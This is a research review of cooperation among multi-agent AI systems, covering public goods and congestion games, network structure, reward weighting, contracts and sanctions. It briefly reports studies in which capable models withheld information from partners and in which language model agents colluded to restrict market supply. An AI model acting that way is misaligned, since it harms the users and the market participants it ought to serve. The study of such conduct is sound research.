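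Mori and Johnson suggest that similar models reason alike and therefore make requests at the same time. But in their runs with three agents and a capacity of one, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, and overload ranged from 25% with agents prompted to be cautious to 89% with agents prompted to be optimistic. Three independent agents that each request 80% of the time would cause overload in 90% of rounds, so frequent requests can explain the high overload rate without synchronisation.

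In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) varied the make-up of the population. Seven agents ran small, older models with 124 to 410 million parameters, and capacity ranged from one to six. Each model received recent demand as a string of digits and predicted the next number. A separate program converted the prediction into a probability that demand would stay within capacity, and each agent had a disposition that made it follow the forecast or do the opposite. In some versions the dispositions changed with experience, and in one version agents also formed groups with others of similar disposition.

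When capacity C was three or less, agents that requested at random with probability C/N caused the least overload, and identical agents that learned caused the most. Diverse agents that learned also caused a lot of overload, but less when they formed groups. When capacity was four or more, diverse agents that learned did best, with almost no overload, and forming groups increased it slightly. In a population of 15, groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and increased it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

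Johnson attributes this to group size. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, which prevented all seven from making requests together. But this also kept demand around three or four when there was room for more.

The design may account for much of the change at a capacity of about half the population. The learners' dispositions started evenly spread between always following the forecast and always opposing it. If the models make similar forecasts, this population makes 3.5 requests on average, whatever the forecast is. That is too many for a capacity of two and leaves nearly half of a capacity of six unused. The random agents' request rate, by contrast, was set using the correct capacity. Their results were also calculated, not produced by running identical language models, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model diversity. It also doesn't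 show that agents form groups on their own, because separate code created the groups.

The scoring also lets an agent win without obtaining the resource. At a capacity of one, agents that tended to follow the forecast won 84% of rounds in the version with groups, while the system was overloaded 91.5% of the time. Requests can succeed only when there is no overload, so these agents must have won mostly by holding back.

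Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, used the same model for ten agents in a contribution game with one common pool and a congestion game with one venue. They varied only who could see whose past actions. In both games, total payoffs tended to fall as agents saw more of one another. Payoffs were lowest when the agents formed two tight communities joined by a bridge. Clusters of observers had no local pool to benefit from, so nothing offset the spread of low contributions within them.

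### Splitting capacity into local pools

Local pools can increase contributions from agents that copy others, but dividing capacity among the pools can make congestion worse. Suppose 100 agents each independently request one unit half the time, and there are 60 units. A single pool is overloaded in about 2% of rounds, because low demand from some agents usually offsets high demand from others. If the operator splits the agents into 20 pools of five with three units each, any given pool is overloaded in about 19% of rounds.

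This advantage depends on agents making their requests independently. Mori and Johnson show that if every pair of agents' requests has a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the factor is 10.9 for 100 agents but only 1.4 for five. In a simple model where a shared tendency causes this correlation, overload occurs about a quarter of the time in either layout. An operator should measure how closely agents' requests coincide before deciding whether to divide capacity.

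### Agents with one owner

Many groups of agents work for a single operator towards a single goal. They face a dilemma only if the operator rewards them separately. In the cache shared by 100 agents, an agent that learns from its own savings contributes when r exceeds 100, whereas one that learns from the group's total savings contributes when r exceeds 1. Telling each agent to finish its own task as quickly as possible can have the same effect as separate rewards.

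Giving every agent the group's total as its score would not produce cooperation among agents that learn by copying each other. Cooperators and defectors would have the same score, so agents would copy at random, and a lone cooperator's strategy would have a 1/N chance of taking over a population of N agents.

Shared goals also don't prevent congestion. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 coding agents that shared one account with a language model provider. Three failed after using about 45,000 tokens each, although the account had enough capacity for all 11. The researchers say that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures.

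They then built a scheduler that sits between the agents and the provider, and tested it on a simulated service. With ten or more agents, 72–100% of agents failed without the scheduler, compared with 0–18% with it. In a simulation of the original incident, 82% of agents still failed when the only measure was a limit on simultaneous requests. The most important feature was automatic retrying, with waits that grew after each failure and included a random delay so that agents did not all try again at once.

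## Does network structure change how language model agents behave?

In each round of a game, a language model agent reads a prompt containing the rules and some history, then makes a choice that depends on this text and on what the model learned in training. Agents usually don't copy their neighbours or train on their rewards during the game. The copying thresholds describe how strategies spread through a population, and the gradient threshold describes how repeated adjustments change a policy. Neither process takes place unless someone also evolves the agents' prompts, as in the GPT-4o societies described earlier, so neither threshold directly predicts what the agents will do.

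Depending on its prompt, a language model may still behave like a trained agent or like one that copies its neighbours. It may calculate that at r = 4, in a group of five, each unit it contributes returns only 0.8 to it, and therefore defect. If the prompt lists what the neighbours earned, it may imitate the highest earner.

The network may also make no difference, as in the simulations of moody conditional cooperators. Suppose an agent contributes 10% of the time if none of its neighbours contributed in the last round and 70% of the time if all of them did, with the probability rising linearly in between. If a share p of agents contributes now, the share in the next round is 0.1 + 0.6p on average, which settles at 25%. This happens on every graph, whether neighbours are fixed or reshuffled, because agents whose neighbours contribute 25% of the time also contribute 25% of the time. For the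 graph to matter, agents must respond in some other way, such as contributing only if at least half their neighbours did, or treating partners they will meet again differently from strangers.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a ring

Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, repeated the ring experiments of Rand and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people, keeping the same payoffs, numbers of neighbours and game lengths. The 50-round version had eight agents and compared a fixed ring with a group whose members met random partners. In the 15-round version, 25 agents played on rings with different values of b/c and k. Han and colleagues ran each setting five times.

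| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring compared with mixed group | More cooperation on the ring | No stable cooperation on the ring | More cooperation in the mixed group |
| Cooperation as b/c and k vary | Stable when b/c exceeds k | About 50% in every setting | High with two neighbours, lower with more |
| Higher earners when b/c exceeds k | Cooperators | Defectors | Defectors |

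GPT-3.5 agents also tended to alternate between cooperating and defecting from one round to the next, which people did not do.

In this game, cooperators earn more than defectors only if the share of cooperators among their neighbours exceeds the share among defectors' neighbours by more than c/b, which is one sixth when b/c is 6. Most GPT-4 agents cooperated, but cooperators still earned less than defectors, so they must have clustered too little to reach this threshold.

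Han and colleagues conclude that the models can't infer what network they are in and instead follow fixed habits from training. The researchers compare GPT-4's habit to tit-for-tat, in which a single defection can start a lasting decline in cooperation. That might explain why GPT-4 cooperated less on the ring, where the same agents meet repeatedly and can keep retaliating, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

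Failing to infer the network can't be the whole explanation, because network reciprocity doesn't require players to know the graph. Simulated players that copy their neighbours form clusters without knowing it. In a separate test, Han and colleagues gave one agent four neighbours that always cooperated, then switched one, two or three of them to defection after five rounds. When only one neighbour still cooperated, GPT-4's cooperation fell almost to zero. GPT-4 therefore responded to its neighbours, but it still didn't cooperate more in a fixed ring than in a mixed group.

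There are two reasons not to generalise from this experiment. First, it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023, and agents now run on far more capable models. Second, the prompt, printed in Han and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the same title, began by asking the model to "pretend you are a human" playing a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, and then offered a dollar for every 300 points. The agents' choices may therefore reflect what the models had read about such experiments more than how they would act when working for a user. Han and colleagues chose this wording because they wanted to know whether language models could stand in for human participants.

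The games were also short, and the prompt gave their length as about 15 rounds, so agents had less reason to build up cooperation. Each setting was run only five times. If average cooperation varied by 10 percentage points between runs, five runs per setting could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

### How the agents behave without a network

Network structure can have little effect on agents that always cooperate or always defect, so it matters how agents behave in ordinary groups. In an early example, Piatti and colleagues (2024) used a platform called GovSim to have language model agents share resources such as a fishery. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that those agents tended to overfish and quickly exhausted the stock.

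In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several models in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Only one group let its members pay to reward or punish each other. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members. If all seven agents joined the same group, each token contributed returned 0.23 tokens to the contributor. The prompt gave the agents no goal.

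| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They all contributed less than the other models, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute to reasoning that favours individual gain. A model that calculates the 0.23 return and acts on it would behave like an own-reward learner without any training. But longer reasoning doesn't always lower contributions, since o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning settings. Other differences in how companies trained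 these models could also explain the lower contributions.

Newer models mostly defect when they play a game only once, whether or not they reason first. *CoopEval* (2026) had six language models play one another in five games, most of them social dilemmas, for more than 50,000 decisions. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports an average one-shot score of 0.072, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The older GPT-4o was the only model that sometimes cooperated, while Gemini defected with its reasoning switched on or off. We can't infer from these one-shot results how the same models would behave on a fixed network, where partners meet again. When they played repeatedly, the average score rose to 0.587.

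Repeated meetings don't always prevent cooperation from collapsing. Ren and colleagues ran 20 GPT-4o mini agents, prompting some to care about the group and others to be self-interested. The agents began with no connections and formed a network as they met. Without a reputation system, they cooperated in only 9% of choices by the end of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In an energy-saving programme that benefited everyone, 19% took part, and in an investment game the success rate was 17%.

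GPT-4o mini contributed about three quarters of its tokens in one experiment and hardly ever cooperated in another. The games differed in their payoffs, whether agents could punish each other, and the personalities assigned in the prompts. Any of these differences could outweigh the effect of a network, so we would learn very little about that effect by comparing a lattice in one study with a mixed group in another.

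Some failures to cooperate have nothing to do with incentives. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, presented at ICML in 2026, gave agents a task in which they lost nothing by sharing information and told them to maximise the group's revenue. Among the eight models tested, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The experimenters automated one side of the agents' communication to separate unwillingness from incompetence, and found that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. When agents lose nothing by helping, every threshold in this report's earlier models is already met, so payoffs alone could not have predicted the withholding.

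Competition between agents may reduce cooperation in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), three language models, instructed to be either selfish or collectively minded, wrote strategies for social dilemmas and turned them into programs. When strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and earned little. Because strategies spread this way, the theory of copying applies more directly here than to agents with fixed prompts.

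### Later experiments that varied the network

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison with people in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They used LLM agents to repeat the 1,229-player experiment described earlier, with the same lattice, irregular network and payoffs. The prompts called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents saw their neighbours' last choices and payoffs.

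The researchers tested nine models on the lattice and used Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to the human level of cooperation. The table shows the share of cooperative choices when neighbours stayed the same and when they changed every round.

| Network | People, fixed | People, changing | Llama 4, fixed | Llama 4, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
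| Irregular network | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

People cooperated about 8 points more with fixed neighbours on both networks. Llama 4 cooperated 5 points more with fixed neighbours on the lattice but 5 points less on the irregular network. Even where average cooperation was similar, the agents made decisions differently from people. On the lattice, for instance, Llama 4 responded to its neighbours in the opposite direction to people after it had defected. The researchers also chose Llama 4 because its overall cooperation resembled people's, so that resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks.

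Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, found a larger difference between networks. Fifty agents running the small model Llama-3.2-3B, each prompted with one of 16 personality types, played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 20 rounds. Both partners cooperated on 47.8% of links in a network where every agent had four neighbours, compared with 42.0% in a scale-free network and 36.7% in a heavily rewired small-world network. Qiu suggests that tight local clusters in the first network protected cooperators, while long-range shortcuts in the small-world network exposed them to exploitation.

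Qiu's own measurements don't fit the explanation that tight clusters protect cooperators. The network with the most cooperation had the lowest clustering coefficient, 0.09, compared with 0.14 in the heavily rewired network. A lightly rewired network had the highest, 0.34, but its cooperation rate of 45.6% was between those of the other two. The networks may still have affected the agents in some other way.

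In the same study, cooperation fell from about 45% to 25% when Qiu removed the information about how many neighbours had cooperated. Removing the history between two partners had almost no effect. The agents therefore seem to have followed the local norm more than they reciprocated a partner's past behaviour.

Personalities mattered most at the hubs of the scale-free network. Giving the best-connected 10% of agents a sociable, considerate personality raised cooperation from 43.8% to 67.5%, while giving them a commanding, goal-driven one lowered it to 28.0%. Part of this change comes directly from the hubs' own choices, which count in each of their many links.

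Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, compared three kinds of network in what they call a public goods game, although it had no shared pools. An agent paid 5 cents for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. Eight agents started with a dollar each, played 16 rounds, and could add or drop links between rounds.

When all eight agents ran the same model, Mistral always cooperated and Llama 3 nearly always did. Gemma 3 cooperated 19% of the time on a small-world network, 47% on a scale-free one and 76% on a random one. Fardnia and colleagues credit the random structure for the highest rate, but the networks also differed in their number of links. In their mixed-model runs, agents started with an average of 6.25 neighbours on the small-world network and 2.5 on the random one. At those averages, cooperating cost 31 cents a round on the small-world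 network and 12.5 cents on the random one. An agent that got nothing back could afford to cooperate for three rounds on the small-world network and eight on the random one before the rules forced it to defect.

Prompt wording also had a large effect. Across the experiment, agents cooperated 65% of the time with a neutral prompt. This rose to 93% when they were told to maximise society's wealth and to 89% when they were told to maximise their own.

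#### The strongest evidence for an effect

The common-pool contribution game of Ilami and Heydari, described earlier, gives the clearest sign that the arrangement of links alone can matter. The ten agents ran Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, and could each contribute up to 20 tokens per round for 20 rounds, with r = 5. Each version had 12 runs.

Ilami and Heydari report total payoffs, with later rounds counting for less. Because each token contributed adds 4 to the group's total, we can convert these payoffs into average contributions:

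| Who observes whom | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nobody observes anyone | 13.1 |
| Everyone observes four others, evenly spread | 12.1 |
| About four others each, in two tight communities | 7.1 |
| Everyone observes everyone | 5.7 |

The graphs in the two middle rows have the same number of links, so the gap between them must come from how the links were arranged. Agents following the straight-line rule described at the start of this section would give the same average on both graphs, so that rule can't explain the gap.

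In the logs, agents also imitated what they saw. An agent tended to contribute about 0.38 tokens more if the agents it observed had contributed one token more in the last round, after allowing for its own previous choice and for what everyone else did. The contributions of agents it couldn't see had almost no such effect. Agents never saw each other's payoffs, so they couldn't pick out the most successful agents to copy, and nothing in this kind of imitation favours cooperators.

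The arrangement of links may matter less when agents' interests agree. It had no significant effect in the two coordination games that Ilami and Heydari tested. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), which covers 480 games of a collective search task, likewise found no significant relationship between the payoffs of its standard language model agents and how many steps apart they were on the network. A modified version of the agents earned less on networks with longer paths.

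### An experiment that could settle the question

No published study seems to have tested current frontier models in a public goods game with local pools while varying the graph. The experiments above used older or smaller models. They also had either one common pool or none, which leaves out the main advantage a lattice gives cooperators.

A suitable test could place 100 agents, all running the same model, in the earlier layout of local caches, with r = 4.5. At that value, death-birth copying favours contributing but an agent's own one-round payoff does not. In a second version, the agents would change places at random every round. In a third, they would form 20 separate groups of five, and each agent would play five games in its group to keep the stakes the same. Each version would run with and without neighbours' earnings in the prompt.

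The results would show what the agents respond to:

| If agents mainly... | Fixed lattice compared with changing places | Separate groups compared with lattice | Effect of hiding earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| calculate their own one-round payoff | Few contributions in both | Few contributions in both | None |
| copy high earners | More on the fixed lattice | Fewer in separate groups | Lattice loses its advantage |
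| reciprocate | More on the fixed lattice | At least as many in separate groups | Little or none |
| follow a habit from training | No difference | No difference | None |

Separate groups help to distinguish copying from reciprocity. Copying high earners spreads defection within such a group, as it does in any single shared pool, but reciprocity should work well there because each agent benefits from its groupmates' contributions in all five games. To distinguish calculation from habit, the experimenters could raise r to 6, where each agent gets back at least what it puts in. Agents that calculate their own payoff should then start to contribute, while agents that follow a habit should not change.

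The prompt should describe a job, such as checking cache entries, without naming a game or asking the model to imitate a person. Each game could have a 2% chance of ending after every round, so that the agents can't predict the last one. Games would then average 50 rounds. If cooperation varies by 10 points between runs, 20 runs per version would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about nine points. That takes around 100,000 decisions per version, about half as many as Ilami and Heydari collected in their whole study. The experimenters should then repeat the test with other models and with several wordings of the prompt, since changing either has shifted cooperation more than most network effects measured so far.

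## Is it better to change the network or the rewards?

When agents stop contributing, their operator can change the network (which agents share pools) or the rewards (what an agent gains by contributing). Agents that copy one another respond to different changes than agents that learn from their own rewards, so the operator first needs to know which kind it has.

### Smaller groups and different links

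Smaller groups lower the r that both kinds of agent need. The table uses the earlier formulas for large graphs with few triangles, where every agent has the same number of neighbours.

| Neighbours | Group size | Own-reward learning | Death-birth copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.57 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 7.36 |

The strongest argument for this approach is that the operator doesn't need to monitor anyone or change any agent's goals. But these figures depend on r staying the same when groups shrink, and it doesn't for a cache whose entries are worth a fixed amount to every reader.

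Agents also learn faster in small pools. Suppose r is 10% above the group size, so an agent gains 0.1 by contributing 1. If the other members contribute half the time, their choices make the agent's reward fluctuate with a standard deviation of 1.1 in a pool of five and 5.5 in a pool of 100. The agent therefore needs about 25 times as many rounds to detect the gain in the large pool.

Rearranging links without changing group size promotes cooperation only among agents that copy others. With eight neighbours per player, moving from a random graph to a square lattice lowers the threshold for cooperation under death-birth updating from 7.36 to 5.79. The threshold for agents that learn from their own rewards stays at 9.

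### Letting agents leave defectors

If links depend on behaviour, an agent's choice affects whom it plays with later, so even an agent that learns only from its own reward has a reason to cooperate. Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) studied an extreme version of this in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, using a two-player game with benefit b and cost c. Each agent has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and moves towards the levels of neighbours who earn more. The strength of a link sets how often two agents play, and it quickly adjusts to the average of their levels. Two full cooperators therefore play at full strength, a full cooperator and a full defector at half strength, and two full defectors not at all.

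If the average level of cooperation is m, these payoffs imply that a full cooperator earns more than a full defector when

b/c > 1 + 1/m.

At m = 0.5, b must be more than 3c. This agrees with the simulations, in which levels started evenly spread between 0 and 1. When b was above about 3c, agents ended up far more cooperative than on a complete network with fixed links. Below that, the difference was negligible.

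Russell and colleagues modelled only imitation, but their payoffs give a similar incentive to agents that learn from their own rewards. In a large population where the average level is m, an agent earns most at a level of m(b − c)/(2c), up to a maximum of 1. This is above the average whenever b exceeds 3c, so self-interested learners would keep raising their levels. Russell and colleagues also cite simulations in which agents learned by reinforcement whom to play with and came to cooperate.

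We can make a rough estimate for the public goods game on a lattice. Suppose an agent's neighbours all contribute, and they shut a defector out of all five pools for one round with probability e. Defecting gains the agent 5 − r now, but a round of exclusion loses it 5r − 5. With a discount factor of γ, it does better to contribute when

r > 5(1 + γe)/(1 + 5γe).

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the threshold is 3.1. The threat of exclusion works only while most agents contribute, because an agent loses nothing by being excluded from empty pools. The neighbours must also be able to tell who defected.

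### Giving weight to other agents' payoffs

An operator that controls training can leave the network alone and reward each agent partly for how well its group-mates do. Suppose an agent counts its own payoff in full and each group-mate's payoff with weight w. Contributing 1 returns r/G to the agent and gives r/G to each of the G − 1 others, so the agent's weighted gain is

r/G − 1 + w(G − 1)r/G.

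This is positive when

r > G/[1 + w(G − 1)].

With w = 0, the threshold is G, as before. With w = 1, it is 1, so the agent contributes whenever the group gains from it. In groups of five, w = 0.1 gives a threshold of 5/1.4, or 3.57, which is exactly the death-birth threshold on a large square lattice with the same group size. These results come from algebra, not experiments. They show when contributing is the agent's better choice, but an agent trained with a particular learning method may still not learn this.

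On the graphs with few triangles, death-birth copying has the same effect on the threshold as giving own-reward learners a weight of 2/[G(G − 1)], which is 0.33 in groups of three, 0.1 in groups of five and 0.003 in groups of 25. A small change to the rewards can therefore promote cooperation among learners as much as the network does among copiers, especially when groups are large.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, derived an equivalent result. They add a fraction α of everyone's total payoff to each player's own, and look for the smallest α at which no player gains by deviating from the outcome that is best for the group. In the public goods game, this α is (1 − r/G)/(r − 1), and w equals α/(1 + α). At r = 3.57 in groups of five, α is one ninth. The required α rises with group size and falls with r. They note that economists have seen free-riding change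 the same way in experiments.

On the lattice, the formula requires an agent to count the shares of everyone in its five pools, including players two steps away. If the agent gives weight w only to its four neighbours' total payoffs, it leaves out 12 of the 20 shares that its contributions create for others. The threshold is then 5/(1 + 1.6w), and w must be 0.25 to lower the threshold to 3.57.

Weights make the biggest difference in large pools. With w = 0.1, the threshold in a single pool of 100 agents falls from 100 to 9.2, and it stays below 10 however large the pool gets. In the earlier example of a cache whose entries are worth 0.9 to each of 100 agents, a weight of 0.0012 is enough to make contributing worthwhile, so the operator doesn't need to split the cache.

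Partial weights may not fully prevent overuse of a shared resource. Apt and Schäfer find that no finite α is enough in the tragedy of the commons. When total use is at the best level for the group, a tiny increase barely reduces the group's total payoff but still benefits the user, so an agent that favours itself even slightly will take a little too much. The remaining overuse should shrink as w approaches 1.

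Adding group-mates' payoffs to each agent's score doesn't help when agents copy high scorers in a single pool. If those payoffs have weight w, a defector still scores 1 − w more than a cooperator. An operator could instead pay agents directly for each unit they contribute. Copiers in a single pool would need a payment of more than 1, the full cost of the unit, while agents that learn from their own rewards need only 1 − r/G, which is 0.2 at r = 4 in groups of five.

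### Changing the learning signal on a lattice

Yang and colleagues tested two such changes on the 200 by 200 lattice with groups of five. MAPPO-LCR, described earlier, gives an agent a bonus for each cooperator in the group it hosts, including itself. The agent's own choice affects only the 0.75 it gets for counting itself, so in a single round the bonus changes its incentives exactly as a fixed reward of 0.75 for contributing would. If the agent were left out of the count, the threshold would return to 5.

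The bonus is set by a strength ζ, and contributing is worthwhile when r exceeds 5 − ζ/4. Yang and colleagues tried strengths from 0.5 to 10 and found that stronger bonuses produced cooperation at lower r, which is consistent with this formula. They chose a strength of 3 because a much larger bonus would outweigh the game's payoffs. At r = 4.4, all agents with the bonus were cooperating within 200 iterations. On the same lattice, about 76% of agents copying by the Fermi rule cooperated, and slightly under half of the Q-learners did.

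*TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines each agent's payoff with a "team utility". A contributor's team utility is its payoff from the group it hosts, while a defector's is zero, however well its group does. The method adjusts the weights on payoff and team utility during training, but the formula keeps them nearly equal. It also adds a penalty when average team utility falls below 0.5.

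Leaving out the penalty and using equal weights, an agent with n contributing neighbours gains by contributing when

r > 30/(n + 6).

The threshold value of r is 3 if all four neighbours contribute, 3.75 if two do, and 5 if none do. Between r = 3 and r = 5, full cooperation and full defection can both persist. Plain PPO agents face a social dilemma in this range, whereas these agents face a coordination problem in which each does best by matching its neighbours.

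The results fit this calculation. Every run ended with all agents cooperating or all defecting. The table shows how many cooperated, worked out from the reported confidence intervals as for PPO-ACT:

| r | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative runs, out of 50 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 29 | 43 | 49 | 50 |

The main comparison in *TUC-PPO* uses a single run at r = 3.3, in which every agent was cooperating within 20 iterations, but only about one in eight runs at this value did so. Runs at the same r probably ended differently because the randomly initialised neural network made agents contribute more often at the start of some runs than others. Plain PPO and copying by the Fermi rule had about the same thresholds as in the earlier PPO study. At r = 5, 55% of Q-learners cooperated.

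Both methods mostly remove the dilemma. With the MAPPO-LCR bonus at r = 4.4, contributing raises an agent's training reward by 0.15, so it no longer has to choose between its own reward and the group's. The game's payoffs still favour defection, and agents trained on those payoffs again would probably stop contributing. An operator that owns all the agents may not mind, because it wants the cache filled and can keep the altered reward. But these experiments don't show that agents can cooperate when their own rewards favour defection.

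### When learners choose their own neighbours

Letting agents move freely can make a group worse off even when nobody switches from contributing to free-riding. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) placed 448 permanent cooperators and 192 permanent defectors on a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produced a resource that spread between patches, and everyone consumed it. An agent's payoff rose with the amount of resource on its patch and fell with the number of agents there. Producing the resource also lowered a cooperator's payoff.

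Each agent had its own Q-table and learned from its own payoff only whether to stay, move left or move right. It could see resource levels and crowding on its own patch and the two beside it, but not which agents were cooperators. After 200 training episodes, Zhang and Zhao stopped the learning and measured welfare, the total payoff of all 640 agents. They trained each version ten times.

Cooperators learned to move towards richer patches. Their production made those patches richer still, which attracted more cooperators. The resulting clusters formed without agents copying one another. A simplified version of the learned behaviour still produced clusters, but these disappeared when Zhang and Zhao removed the preference for richer patches.

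Clusters like these lowered welfare here, from 2199 under random movement to 1759 when only cooperators learned, although they protect cooperators in many copying models. Total production didn't depend on where the cooperators were, so clustering raised the benefit from the resource only slightly, from 2998 to 3066, while the loss from crowding rose from 352 to 858. The cooperators had more of the resource around them, but even their average payoff fell, from 3.38 to 3.23.

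Crowding causes large losses because an agent that joins a patch also lowers the reward of everyone already there. If the 640 agents spread out evenly, with ten on each patch, crowding reduces their total reward by 320. If they gather evenly on half the patches, the reduction is 640. A learner takes into account only its own loss from crowding, not the loss it causes other agents.

Zhang and Zhao therefore reduced each agent's reward during training by the amount its presence lowered the total payoff of the others on its patch. They still measured welfare using the original payoffs.

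| Who learns, and at what rate | Welfare without charge | Welfare with charge |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators only (0.05) | 1759 | 2038 |
| Both at the same rate (0.05) | 1977 | 2203 |
| Cooperators 0.2, defectors 0.05 | 1783 | 2176 |
| Cooperators 0.05, defectors 0.0125 | 1599 | 2193 |
| Cooperators 0.2, defectors 0.00625 | 781 | 1617 |

The charge recovered about 63% of the loss when only cooperators learned, and nearly all of it in the next three rows. Recovery was partial in the last row, where the clusters still travelled around the ring as bands in eight of the ten runs. This pattern arises when the agents come to prefer the same direction. The charge covers crowding but not how an agent's movements affect other agents' supply of the resource, which may partly explain why recovery was sometimes incomplete.

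These gains may not last under longer training. When both types learned at the same rate without the charge, welfare fell from 1,977 after 200 episodes to 1,587 after about 1,500, as clusters kept growing. Zhang and Zhao report results with the charge only at the 200-episode mark. Because each agent's type was fixed, the experiment also can't show whether a charge would persuade defectors to contribute.

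A similar charge suits a shared call allowance. In the earlier example, an agent that triples its requests gains 150 calls at the expense of the other nine agents, and charging it for those calls cancels its gain.

### Contracts, mediators and sanctions

Agents with different owners may accept new rules for their interactions even if nobody can change what they want. *CoopEval* compared several such rules among agents told to maximise their own points. One game was a three-player public goods game with r = 1.5, in which each player earns 1 if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate.

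Under repetition, agents played the same partners many times. Under reputation, they met new partners each round and saw records of past behaviour. Under mediation, they could let a third party choose for them, using a rule that depended on which other players had also delegated their choice. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

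| Mechanism | Average payoff | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.017 | 3% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 1.051 | 10% |
| Reputation, partners only | 1.086 | 17% |
| Repetition | 1.166 | 33% |
| Mediation | 1.237 | 47% |
| Contracts | 1.438 | 88% |

Contracts change the rewards. In this game, a player gains 0.5 by defecting. If a contract makes every defector pay 0.3 to each of the other two players, a defector pays 0.6 in total and ends up 0.1 worse off than by cooperating, whatever the others do. About 94% of the contracts that agents proposed for this game made cooperating at least as good as defecting in every case.

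Repetition and reputation are closer to network changes, because they alter whom an agent meets and what it knows about them. Agents did better with fixed partners than with changing ones, even though they could see their new partners' records. But agents couldn't refuse to play with a known defector, so this didn't test rewiring.

When models with higher payoffs became more common in the population, repetition, mediation and contracts each brought average payoffs to within 0.003 of the maximum. *CoopEval* proves that mediation and contracts can support cooperation among self-interested players, and that repetition and the fuller form of reputation can do so if players expect enough further rounds. Everyone defecting also remains a stable outcome under all of these mechanisms. Tewolde suggests that contracts did best because they state the new incentives openly, while an agent shown a partner's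 record has to work out what it means. Tewolde warns that these results apply to particular versions of each mechanism, and that other versions might rank differently.

Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. Under contracts, Qwen3-30B earned an average of 1.776, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.846, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. Claude's results varied widely between repeats, but an owner might still hesitate to let its agent negotiate such payments.

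Enforced rules can also stop agents from cooperating in ways that harm others. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and Galisai, 2026) simulated markets in which language model agents could collude by restricting supply. Public rules with consequences for breaking them cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Each condition had 90 runs across six combinations of models.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues), a position paper presented at ICML in 2026, argues that researchers should test models together with the rules they operate under. It focuses on sanctions, but warns that punishments can set off further punishments and that a group may fail to recover after a mistake. It therefore recommends sanctions that agents can understand, that fit the offence and that can be reversed. *Designing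 Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes comparing matched populations of agents under different institutions. The same design could compare network changes with reward changes.

### Who sets the weights, and who would accept them?

A single operator can give all its agents the same weights, but independent owners have a reason to change theirs. Suppose every agent on the lattice has w = 0.1 and r = 4, so they all contribute and earn 15 each. If one owner resets its agent's weight to zero, that agent defects and earns 16. Every owner would like the others to keep their weights, so the owners now face the dilemma that the agents faced. Tewolde similarly points out that in an open system, nobody can assume that every agent's prompt contains the same moral instructions.

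Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, object that it may not be rational for a self-interested owner to build extra rewards into an agent. They propose contracts in which agents commit in advance to passing part of their actual rewards to one another. If each member of a group keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others, contributing 1 changes an agent's final reward by r/G − s. Contributing therefore increases the agent's reward whenever s is below r/G.

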